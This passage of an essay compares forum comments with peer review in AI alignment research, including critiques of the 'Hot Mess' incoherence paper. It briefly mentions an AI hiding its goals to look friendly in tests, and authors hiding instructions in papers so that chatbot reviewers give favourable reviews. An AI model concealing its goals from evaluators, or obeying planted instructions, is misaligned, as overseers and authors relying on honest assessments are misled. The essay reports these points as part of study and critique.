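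The comments under the critique also show signs of sympathy. One commenter suspected that the authors had tuned the model to fit their intuitions and found the marketing somewhat misleading, but felt torn because the forecast had at least been "good propaganda". Another reader objected that nobody should mislead people, even to support an important conclusion. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned some parameters toward his existing beliefs unintentionally. He was considering a disclaimer about how much of the forecast came from judgment, but worried that readers outside the rationalist community would then dismiss the forecast as useless. He added that this might be motivated reasoning.

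### The "hot mess" paper

In early 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether advanced AI is likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. Forum readers had more reason to dislike this paper's conclusion, because much of the alignment writing on LessWrong is about the first kind of failure. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship program, and two of the five authors were Anthropic employees.

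They typically gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its typical answer, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from scatter:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. If all its errors come from scatter, it scores 1.

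Errors on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests became more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed, but in the abstract Hägele and colleagues emphasized that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". They suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a misaligned goal.

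RobertM (2026) published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, on LessWrong on 4 February. The main complaint was that the researchers gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning, then drew conclusions that relied on the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a rock that never does anything different would count as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would get an incoherence score of almost 1, although it makes hardly any errors.

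RobertM also disputed the emphasis on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The increases in another family, Qwen3, looked like noise, and Hägele and colleagues called the trend on its hardest questions noisy. The increase was clearer in an artificial task, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew. But the smallest networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from optimizing for another target.

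One of the paper's authors soon agreed in the comments on the critique that "coherence" had been a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. In a later reply, an author apologized for "sloppy" parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, and said the post had been revised. But the author thought RobertM was wrong about the paper, and pointed out that two of the three settings in its main figure on scale showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence.

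This is a weak defense, because one of those two settings is the artificial task and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI systems, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence and coherence. Only the third setting tests ordinary language models, and its results are mixed.

The revised blog post is more careful. Hägele and colleagues now call the measure "error incoherence" and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original said "evidence". They also added a paragraph about the limits of their framework to the section on implications. They kept an example in which an AI is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The paper passed peer review and appeared at ICLR in 2026. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* also uses "error incoherence", but it still includes the disputed sentence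 about larger models.

RobertM also had to make corrections. The post originally claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. A commenter, David Johnston, called this false, and RobertM changed it to say that coherence stayed the same or increased in most of them. Johnston also thought RobertM had dismissed the paper's question too quickly. If a powerful AI pursues the wrong goal effectively, its failures should be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence against that picture. RobertM replied that an AI hiding its goals could look incoherent but friendly during the tests. Johnston thought that the paper offered extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, but that it was good to have found a way to study the question.

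Some of the other hostile commenters said they hadn't read the paper. RobertM was also defending a view common on the site, so this case is weaker evidence than the AI 2027 case on whether forum readers will criticize their own side. The criticism should still be judged on its merits, and later measurements supported part of it.

### Measuring incoherence again

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data in October 2026 (*An Investigation of Model Coherence*). They showed that when each answer is a single letter, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is correct, the answers that differ from it are the wrong answers, so the score is 1 however rarely the model is wrong. Using the original team's code, they confirmed that a model with eight right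 answers out of nine scores 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

This can make larger models look less coherent just because they are more accurate. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right six times and gives the same wrong answer to the second every time. Four of its answers differ from its usual ones and 14 are wrong, so its incoherence score is 4/14, or about 0.29. A larger model gets each question right nine times out of ten. Its two wrong answers are also the only two that differ from its usual ones, so it scores 2/2, or 1.

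Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, a general knowledge test, all four *fell* from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families. The team found the same on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues could answer that they meant to describe what a model's errors are like, not how often it makes them. A model that usually answers a question correctly but occasionally gets it wrong does make inconsistent errors. But if the score rises largely because the model gets more questions right, the increase is very weak evidence about whether a future system would pursue a goal consistently.

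Graham and colleagues also questioned whether varied answers show incoherence at all, since a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference. For their main experiment, they wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. They warn that a good result doesn't prove a model coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

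The finding about longer reasoning has held up better. RobertM thought the team could have reported it honestly on its own, and a coauthor called it extremely robust. Because models may simply reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They found more incoherence in answers with longer than median reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.

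*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, accepts the correlation between reasoning length and incoherence but explains it differently. For many questions, a short plausible chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers, while a long one could justify several. The correlation would then come from the questions and wouldn't be evidence about the models. The paper's data partly support this explanation. On GPQA, incoherence rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way for Qwen3 models of every size, as expected if the questions were responsible. But the rate of increase differed between model families, so the questions can't be the whole explanation.

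## What forum comments catch and what peer reviewers catch

Most forum posts never get a critic as determined as titotal was with AI 2027, and most papers go through peer review without controversy. Comparing the two systems requires evidence about ordinary posts and papers.

### How much scrutiny a post gets

The best figures for LessWrong come from its annual Review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, people wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Users nominated 671 of them (14%), and 196 (4%) received at least one review and a positive vote total. The top 50, about 1%, go into a "Best of LessWrong" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, 135 of whom cast six or more votes.

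These figures cover every topic on the site, so the share for alignment posts could be higher or lower. Voters in the Review choose the posts they think have lasting value, so finding errors isn't its main purpose. Authors may review their own work, and the organizer listed one self-review among the most interesting. But the process has room for dissent. The organizer praised the reviewer whom voters disagreed with most, and said one of his reviews had changed the organizer's vote.

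Most criticism arrives much earlier, in the comments, and nobody has published a comparable count for those. In *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, an informal attempt from early 2022, a user went through about 200 Alignment Forum posts looking for original research that had at least 20 karma and was more than two weeks old, but had no comments or links from other people on the forum. The user pointed out that several kinds of post could meet these criteria without anything having gone wrong, for example posts that are clear and self-contained.

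The search began with a post that needed readers but had no comments after five weeks. In it, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author proposed a formal solution, with proofs, to a problem that had been open for years. One reader explained that they had really wanted to look into it, put it off because the notation was dense and unfamiliar, and then forgot. Volunteers can always put off reading a post and forget it, and they are most likely to do so with the long technical posts that most need checking. A journal editor would have had to find somebody who at least agreed to read the proofs. Kosoy later helped keep the Review going, and the organizer of the 2024 round singled her out for it.

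### Who comments and who stays away

In 2019 a LessWrong user who had attended a retreat for alignment researchers reported that the vast majority of them rarely or never posted or commented. In the resulting thread, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, people gave reasons including harsh criticism, downvotes, being ignored, and leaving a public record of having been wrong. One researcher avoided quick comments because they would contain errors that people forgive in conversation but that would reflect badly on the commenter.

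Rohin Shah, who later argued with Thornley about coherence theorems, had a different reason. He thought most participants held a set of assumptions he didn't share, which he called "viewpoint X". It included a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, and a preference for precision over robustness to errors. He looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and classified all of them as viewpoint X, excluding newsletters and a retrospective. In his own series of posts, the chapter with his actual view got fewer votes than most of the material meant to lead people with viewpoint X toward it.

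This is one person's classification of a small sample, made years ago, and he admitted he hadn't defined the category precisely. It is still fairly direct evidence for the charge that forum readers are sympathetic, because it concerns votes, posts and replies, not just outsiders' impressions. Another participant in the thread said he didn't want karma to pull his taste in research toward the site's average, and would rather the field gained people who had found their own way into it.

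Shah also doubted that forum comments deal with details. In a later discussion of whether the LessWrong Review could serve as peer review for alignment, he predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. He thought typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details. Someone objected that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. Shah accepted this but kept his prediction. He gave detailed feedback on papers in private, and estimated that making it public might take ten times as much work.

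The critiques of natural latents, causal scrubbing and AI 2027 were very detailed. But they took days or weeks of work by people who chose what to critique, so they are compatible with Shah's view of the typical comment. Private feedback also makes forum comments harder to compare with peer review, because a post without comments may have had several careful readers before it was published.

The forum's design gives authors a reason to seek that private feedback first. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wanted the Alignment Forum to be his main source of criticism, since more researchers read it than he knew personally. But once a post was public, he felt awkward sending it to people who read the forum anyway. He therefore published as late as he could, even though he wanted to publish early.

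Some people who want to take part in the Alignment Forum can't. A doctoral student in interpretability who co-wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* had applied three times by the spring of 2021 and never heard back. He finally got answers through a friend who was a member. He wrote that it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it with researchers there, than to get his post onto the forum.

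The moderators apologized for the bad experience and explained that they used the application form only to inform occasional rounds of invitations. When they were planning the forum, almost every researcher they consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because the comments would be too poor. Anyone could still comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, and someone would usually promote a good comment within a day. The student answered that this left newcomers waiting and hoping, with no way to ask for a decision or find out why a comment hadn't been promoted. Conferences, by contrast, take months but are expected to answer every submission.

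### Is the community as closed as critics think?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the wider AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They analyzed its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research sustain each other. In their example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company, reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings, and later realizes that the same community is shaping what governments and the media think about AI.

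Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and mostly left out parallel ones. Without a comparison group, a reader can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than, say, theoretical physics. A description of how people came to believe something also doesn't settle whether it is true. Ahmed has since interviewed members of the community, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk where she would present preliminary findings.

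The paper also had a friendly review process. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and the two editors of the special issue in which the paper appeared, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell had asked around for papers about power in AI that hadn't found a publisher, and the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process "supportive" and said he was proud of it. He thought earlier reviewers had been unfair to tell some of the contributors that their papers were too negative about a community or generalized too much about people.

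If he was right, ordinary reviewers were protecting their own field from criticism, and if not, the special issue removed a useful check. Either way, a peer-reviewed paper on an insular community was reviewed by people who shared its authors' concerns. "Peer-reviewed" covers very different procedures, and readers can rarely tell which one a paper went through.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure insularity. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased decisions. They then linked coauthors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

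By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the gap is real but not enormous. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used some vocabulary from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields fragile, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure is still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. They also write that removing the best-connected authors breaks the links much faster than in randomized networks. But in their own results, removing 100 authors cuts the share of paths running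 through the top 5% from 88% to 82%, compared with a drop from 77% to 44% in a network with randomly rewired links.

Coauthoring papers is also different from reading one another's work, as they acknowledge. A safety researcher might know the fairness literature thoroughly without ever having written a paper with a fairness researcher. The data included neither preprints nor forum posts, so the study can't show whether forums make the separation worse. It does show that two communities can publish at the same refereed conferences for years and seldom write papers together.

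### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS program, tested peer review by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees judged, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee therefore rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

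Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × ¼ × ¾), and each would reject three quarters of the other's choices. The real committees disagreed less than that, but not by as much as authors and readers might hope. The field's growth hadn't made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary by 2021, when the organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers at a conference more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the organizers again estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were rerun.

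Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

These experiments measure how consistently committees judge papers, not how accurately. Two committees can disagree about a correct paper because one finds it dull, or both accept a wrong one because nobody checked the proof. For the dispute about forums, the results mostly weaken the inference, which outsiders tend to make, that a rejected paper is unsound. Acceptance at NeurIPS is some evidence that a paper is sound, but another committee might have accepted a paper that was rejected.

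### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested accuracy more directly. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports mentioned an average of two of the eight.

Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial, published in 2008, with 607 BMJ reviewers. They sent every reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers made little difference. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

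Editors use several reviewers partly because any one reviewer misses many errors. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, and they work independently, three reviewers together would catch about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because reviewers with similar training tend to find the same errors.

These rates don't carry over directly to alignment research, because the reviewers were judging clinical trials and the researchers had chosen the errors. Reviewers may also stop listing flaws once they have found two good reasons to reject a paper. Still, the studies show that competent reviewers routinely miss major flaws that the researchers know are there. A forum author who skips peer review gives up a check that misses many serious errors, and a proof or an experiment may still need checking by others after a referee approves it.

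### Tai's formula

Referees can also miss a rediscovery, even of a method in standard calculus textbooks. In February 1994, *Diabetes Care* published a paper in which Mary Tai presented a model for finding the area under a curve of blood glucose measurements. Researchers use this area to summarize how a patient's body handles sugar. "Tai's Model" divides the area into rectangles and triangles and adds up their areas.

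Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 at the start and 140 after 30 minutes. The rectangle has an area of 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the triangle on top has an area of ½ × 30 × 40 = 600, which makes 3,600. Multiplying the width by the average of the two heights gives 30 × 120, also 3,600. In general, for measurements *y*₀, *y*₁, … at times *t*₀, *t*₁, …, the area is the sum of

(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) · (*y*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ₊₁)/2

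over all the intervals. This is the trapezoid rule, which students have learned for centuries.

The journal published letters pointing this out that October, eight months after the paper. Tai answered that she had worked out the method independently in 1981, and that colleagues had started using it and wanted a publication they could cite. Several hundred publications have since cited the paper, some of them as a joke.

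The method is correct, and Tai reported that other formulas used in her field gave badly wrong areas, so the rediscovery probably did some good. But the referees evidently didn't recognize the method, or didn't object. Editors choose referees who know a paper's subject, and recognizing this method required knowledge of a different subject.

LessWrong's readers would very likely have recognized the trapezoid rule. *From Paperclips to Bombs* quotes survey figures showing that 56.5% of the site's members work in computing. But these readers did not point Garrabrant to Holmström and Milgrom when he wrote about Goodhart's law. Readers can point out only the prior work they know, and a forum has no editor to notice that a post needs an economist and find one.

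Having an editor choose the reviewers doesn't always help either. Schwarz recognized the precedents for functional decision theory, but "Catastrophic Goodhart" went through peer review without citing Dawid. Forum comments and peer review both rely on people having seen an idea before, and neither requires anyone to search systematically for prior work.

### Reviews written by machines

The older experiments rest on the assumption that reviewers read the papers, which has become less safe. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analyzed 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It classified 21% as entirely written by AI and found signs of AI use in more than half. A detector's result doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular review, but authors had already been complaining about long, vague reviews that asked for irrelevant analyses.

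ICML, another large machine learning conference, condemned reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. According to Transformer, it also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favorable review from a chatbot. For the 2026 conference, the organizers hid their own instructions in the manuscripts to make a language model put particular phrases into its review. In March 2026 they rejected 497 submissions because each had an author who, as a reviewer, had agreed not to use a language model and used one anyway.

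Reviewers have also let invented references through. In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells detection tools, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. That is roughly 1% of the papers, and a false reference doesn't make a result wrong, but these misses suggest that reviewers spend little time on the literature. An important paper that was never cited is harder to catch than an invented reference, because the reviewer has to know about it already, while anyone can check a cited paper by searching for its title.

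Language models can improve reviews too. In a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025, the organizers used one to comment on thousands of human reviews, with suggestions such as making vague complaints more specific or checking whether the paper already answered them. About 27% of the reviewers who received these comments revised their reviews. A model might also be good at finding old results under unfamiliar names, which forums and conferences both do poorly. But someone would have to ask it to do that, and a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot to save time probably won't.

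### Timing, names and the duty to reply

Conference reviewers can reject a paper or have it changed, but most machine learning papers are already public as preprints by then. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Reviewers mainly control the official version and the prestige that goes with it. Forum readers see a post when it is new and the author still cares about it, and a good comment can arrive within hours. After a week or two the post is off the front page, and the author may be the only person who sees a correction.

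Authors' names affect how people judge a paper. In an experiment reported in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the co-author's. NeurIPS and TMLR hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason, though a preprint can reveal them. On LessWrong the author's name appears above the post, and regular readers recognize the names.

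Hiding a reviewer's name protects a junior researcher who criticizes a senior one, but it also protects a careless reviewer. Godlee's team found that neither removing authors' names from a paper nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses the reviewers caught. Forum users can get some of this protection from a pseudonym, as titotal did, but a pseudonym builds a reputation of its own. The researchers who feared looking foolish in public didn't have that worry about an anonymous report to an editor.

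Forum authors don't have to answer critics. Yudkowsky left several questions under Thornley's post unanswered, which may have lost him some readers' respect but had no other consequence. Social pressure does make some authors reply, as an editor would. Shah said he expected to find certain critical comments useless but would feel obliged to answer them. Another participant in the same thread felt a need to respond so that bystanders wouldn't think there was no good answer. Some researchers chose not to post at all because of that obligation. In peer review, the author must satisfy the editor, but usually only once. After publication, Tai was not obliged to change her paper, just as Wentworth was not obliged to change his posts.

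One advantage of forum arguments is that anyone can read them. A later reader of Thornley's post can see which objections he conceded and where the other side stopped answering. Most journals keep their reviews private, though ICLR publishes its reviews and the authors' replies, including those for many rejected papers. If Schwarz hadn't published his objections to functional decision theory, the next person to write about the theory would have had to rediscover them.

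### What nobody has measured

No study has measured what share of the errors in alignment posts the comments catch, or even what share of posts get a comment that examines the argument. Nobody has sent the same alignment manuscripts to both referees and forum readers. Godlee and Schroter could calculate detection rates only because they had planted the errors.

The failed proof about natural latents tested readers much like a planted error would, but one theorem isn't enough to estimate how often readers catch errors. The two people who found the flaw had also been looking for a proof to practice on.

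Planting errors in forum posts to see whether commenters catch them would deceive thousands of readers who hadn't agreed to take part, some of whom might build on the false results before the researchers disclosed them. A less objectionable study would take posts that later became conference papers, have experts list the errors in the original versions, and check which errors commenters had caught, which reviewers had caught, and which remained in the published papers. ICLR's public reviews would make this feasible for at least some of the papers. The study would still leave out posts that never became papers, which include most of the conceptual work that critics complain about.

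## Attempts to add literature reviews and referees

Some of the people who complain about the forums' lack of rigor also write there, and they have tried to fix it by asking authors to cite more, moving posts to academic archives, reviewing one another's work and, in 2026, opening a journal.

### Related-work sections

In late 2022 Lawrence Chan drafted a post arguing that LessWrong and Alignment Forum authors should normally include a related-work section. He thought many of them were repeating academic work, or doing work that would have gone much better if they had known the literature. Authors would have to read at least some earlier work to explain how their posts differed from it, and readers could more easily tell what each post contributed. Chan also wanted to reach academics, who were ignoring good safety research done outside universities.

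Two of his examples are Nanda's post on modular addition, which had no related-work section, and Wentworth's posts on natural abstractions. Wentworth mentioned physics and statistics, but not the machine learning research on whether different networks learn the same features.

Some authors disliked the idea of adding literature reviews because they felt it would force them to share credit with academics. Others thought the academic literature had nothing to offer on their topics. Chan found these reasons "kind of silly" and noted that a good related-work section often explains why the existing work is bad. But he also thought that people who dismissed AI safety research as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. In his experience, the literature rarely has the exact answer one wants but often has useful ideas.

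By 2026 Chan had largely stopped pushing for these sections. AI safety had become more academic, so authors needed less encouragement. He had also been reviewing for machine learning conferences, where papers must cover related work, and the results had disappointed him. Authors learn some names but rarely search systematically, and many describe the papers they cite so badly that they seem to have read only the abstracts. With a language model, they can now write the section after reading even less. He had also come to think that knowing a literature is harder than he once assumed, and that junior researchers often lack the skills to read papers quickly and check their understanding. He thought teaching those skills, or writing literature reviews himself, would help more.

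"Causal Scrubbing", which Chan co-wrote at about the time of his draft, fits his later view. Its related-work section left out the Stanford papers on causal abstraction, even though the team knew them. Chan's disappointment is mostly about whether the requirement makes authors search for prior work, but a related-work section can also tell readers which ideas the author knows to be old. Wentworth's readers would have benefited from that even if he hadn't read any more papers.

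### Putting posts on arXiv

Most machine learning papers first appear on arXiv, an archive with moderators but no peer review. In 2022 a proposal circulated on the Alignment Forum that authors should put their more substantial posts on arXiv so that academics would find and cite them. Supporters thought this could sometimes take less than an hour. One commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting usually took under 15 minutes.

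Nanda tried to put his post on modular addition on arXiv. He uploaded it as a PDF printout, and the moderators rejected it as a "blog post", which arXiv doesn't accept. He hired someone for about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians and computer scientists use, but arXiv rejected that version too. One of the moderators had apparently liked the content. A commenter blamed the formatting for the first rejection, but that explains the second one less well. Another author hired someone to turn a long series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF. ArXiv rejected it without giving a reason, and the author put it on a less selective archive.

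Converting a forum post into a paper can take far longer than an hour, even when it succeeds. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theory of agents, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. David Manheim, who had suggested the conversion, estimated that he had added between 20 and 60 hours. The total of about 150 hours surprised him. He thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the work, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins had not.

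Manheim had also pushed for Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law to become a paper. Turning the post into one took about another hundred hours, partly because he disagreed with some of it and wanted to extend it. An archive can make forum work easier for academics to find, and they cited the paper seven times in its first year and about 50 times after that. Manheim considered the exposure well worth the work. But he regretted putting another of his papers on arXiv, because he hadn't realized that Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. Nothing in arXiv's format or moderation had alerted him, since its moderators don't look for prior work.

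ArXiv has since become stricter. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This affects the conceptual posts that critics complain about most, since many of them argue for a position. In 2022 the advice was to submit such work to "Computers and Society", a category within that section. In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap response to AI. Few forum authors write that much, but the limit rules out another idea from 2022, that volunteers could pick suitable posts, format them and submit them in bulk on the authors' behalf.

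### Whether papers are worth the time

When David Krueger urged safety researchers in 2023 to write for academic venues, Manheim supported him in the comments. He argued that publication is a public good. The author does most of the work and other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought that researchers who write only for the forums can easily mistake duplicated work for progress, because no referee points out the duplication. He wrote for both kinds of outlet, and found that writing for review forced him to think more clearly.

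An alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience disagreed. He argued that grants and jobs already reward visible signs of progress, so researchers are more likely to publish too much than too little. For some projects, getting a paper into a conference would cut the amount of research by half or more, and could change which questions people chose to work on. A blog post that avoids alignment jargon can reach the same machine learning researchers in a fraction of the time. He had published no refereed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He wrote blog posts for neuroscientists instead, and when a post discussed someone's work, he sometimes emailed that person for feedback before publishing it. Some neuroscientists told him he might be the first person to read their papers closely, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

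Manheim replied that this was fine but very unusual, and that early-career researchers without a PhD would struggle to be taken seriously if they had no papers. He agreed that authors could start with arXiv, and said they could also submit to a journal for the feedback and decide later whether to finish the process.

I think both are right about part of the problem. The emails probably brought better criticism than a conference would have, but I think that was only because the author already knew which field to ask.

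### Twelve reviewers for MIRI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky asked for impressive people to assess the Singularity Institute's arguments on the record. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had helped to found, arranged a similar assessment of the institute, by then called MIRI. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so it set up a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five belonged to "Agent Foundations", MIRI's mathematical research program on how an ideal agent would reason and decide.

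Soares (2016) reports in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that there were twelve reviewers, four of them Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside experts. Yudkowsky wrote down his views on MIRI's research methods before the reviews came in, so nobody could accuse him of inventing a defense afterwards.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, also published the reports as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the three papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about how a formal logical system can reason about itself. It had already appeared in the proceedings of a theorem-proving conference, and the three new reviews, one external and two internal, gave it more scrutiny from referees than most papers get.

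According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought MIRI's program had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also compared the reviewed work to what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Despite "strong reservations", it gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning an AI's values and might improve.

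A commenter who pressed Soares about the grant understood him to say that MIRI had chosen some technically unimpressive papers because they showed a researcher developing promising ideas. If so, the commenter thought, this was a surprising mistake, because outsiders doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work. Choosing papers this way also makes the reviews a less reliable guide to the rest of that work.

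Journal referees mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new, while a funder also needs to know whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Outside experts can be bad judges of that if they don't share the researchers' picture of the future, and MIRI's defenders could discount the verdict for this reason. But when Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, it recalled that in 2016 it had also found the technical quality of the research difficult to evaluate, even with all those reviews.

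### Shimi's journal and reviews

The Alignment Forum's founders had expected a forum to provide "much faster and more comprehensive" peer review than a journal, according to Pablo (2022) on the EA Forum's wiki. By 2020 Adam Shimi doubted that it did. He proposed a journal for AI safety, arguing that researchers who published only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum could find it very hard to get deep feedback.

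One commenter, who had published several refereed papers in physics, was surprised that anyone would look to peer review for useful feedback. The only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. The other comments were all about whether the work deserved to be published, and they suspected that peer review mainly controls status. They also questioned Shimi's remark that the Alignment Forum wasn't very open to new ideas, since a journal would probably be harder to get into. Shimi answered that the forum had a particular style of research, and that people who read nothing else would miss other work, such as research from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

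The physicist later became more favorable to peer review. Others had told them that it sometimes works well, and they realized they would put more effort into a review if asked to assess a specific piece of work. This is a good argument for having editors. Kosoy's proofs went without comments for five weeks, although at least one reader had meant to study them. A personal request and a deadline might have been enough to get comments.

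Shimi's journal never appeared. In 2021 he and two colleagues tried a simpler approach, publishing long reviews of Alignment Forum posts they had chosen, but they completed only a few. One reason may be that public reviews take much more work than private feedback. Shah estimated that making his own private feedback public might take ten times as much work. Volunteer reviewers also get little credit.

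### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

Organizers of a mathematical alignment conference tried paying reviewers instead. ILIAD (2025) announced ODYSSEY, the second conference in its series, as a five-day, mostly participant-led event for more than 100 researchers. It also invited papers for refereed proceedings and offered a featured talk to authors whose papers the reviewers provisionally accepted.

Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 for a *reviewer abstract*, a short public assessment published alongside the authors' own abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the reviewer abstract, an accepted paper cost about $850. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, reports that the first round of reviews arrived promptly but that reviewers were slow to respond after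 the conference. That may mean journals should pay for the whole conversation, though the conference deadline could also explain the difference. The organizers hadn't yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers when they described the scheme, so this is weak evidence that money made the reviews better.

The abstracts are easier to judge. Under the instructions, each abstract should cover a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work in 150 to 500 words, and the reviewer should describe a specific weakness instead of just calling something weak.

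One example concerns a paper about very wide neural networks with random weights. It shows that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function, the rule φ that each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. The reason for the zero average is simple. Suppose two inputs produce independent standard normal values *z*₁ and *z*₂ at one layer. Their covariance at the next layer is then proportional to

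E[φ(*z*₁)φ(*z*₂)] = (E[φ(*z*)])²,

which is zero only if φ averages zero. The popular function max(*z*, 0) averages about 0.40, and this gives the two outputs a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. Subtracting 0.40 from the function removes the correlation.

In their abstract, the authors say they "establish" the result. The reviewer explains which part of the theory was already known and calls the new part a useful but "fairly straightforward extension of known results". The reviewer also traces the paper's main conjecture, about when a surprising property of a network must have a short explanation, to earlier work on circuits. A reader from another field would have struggled to work this out from the abstract.

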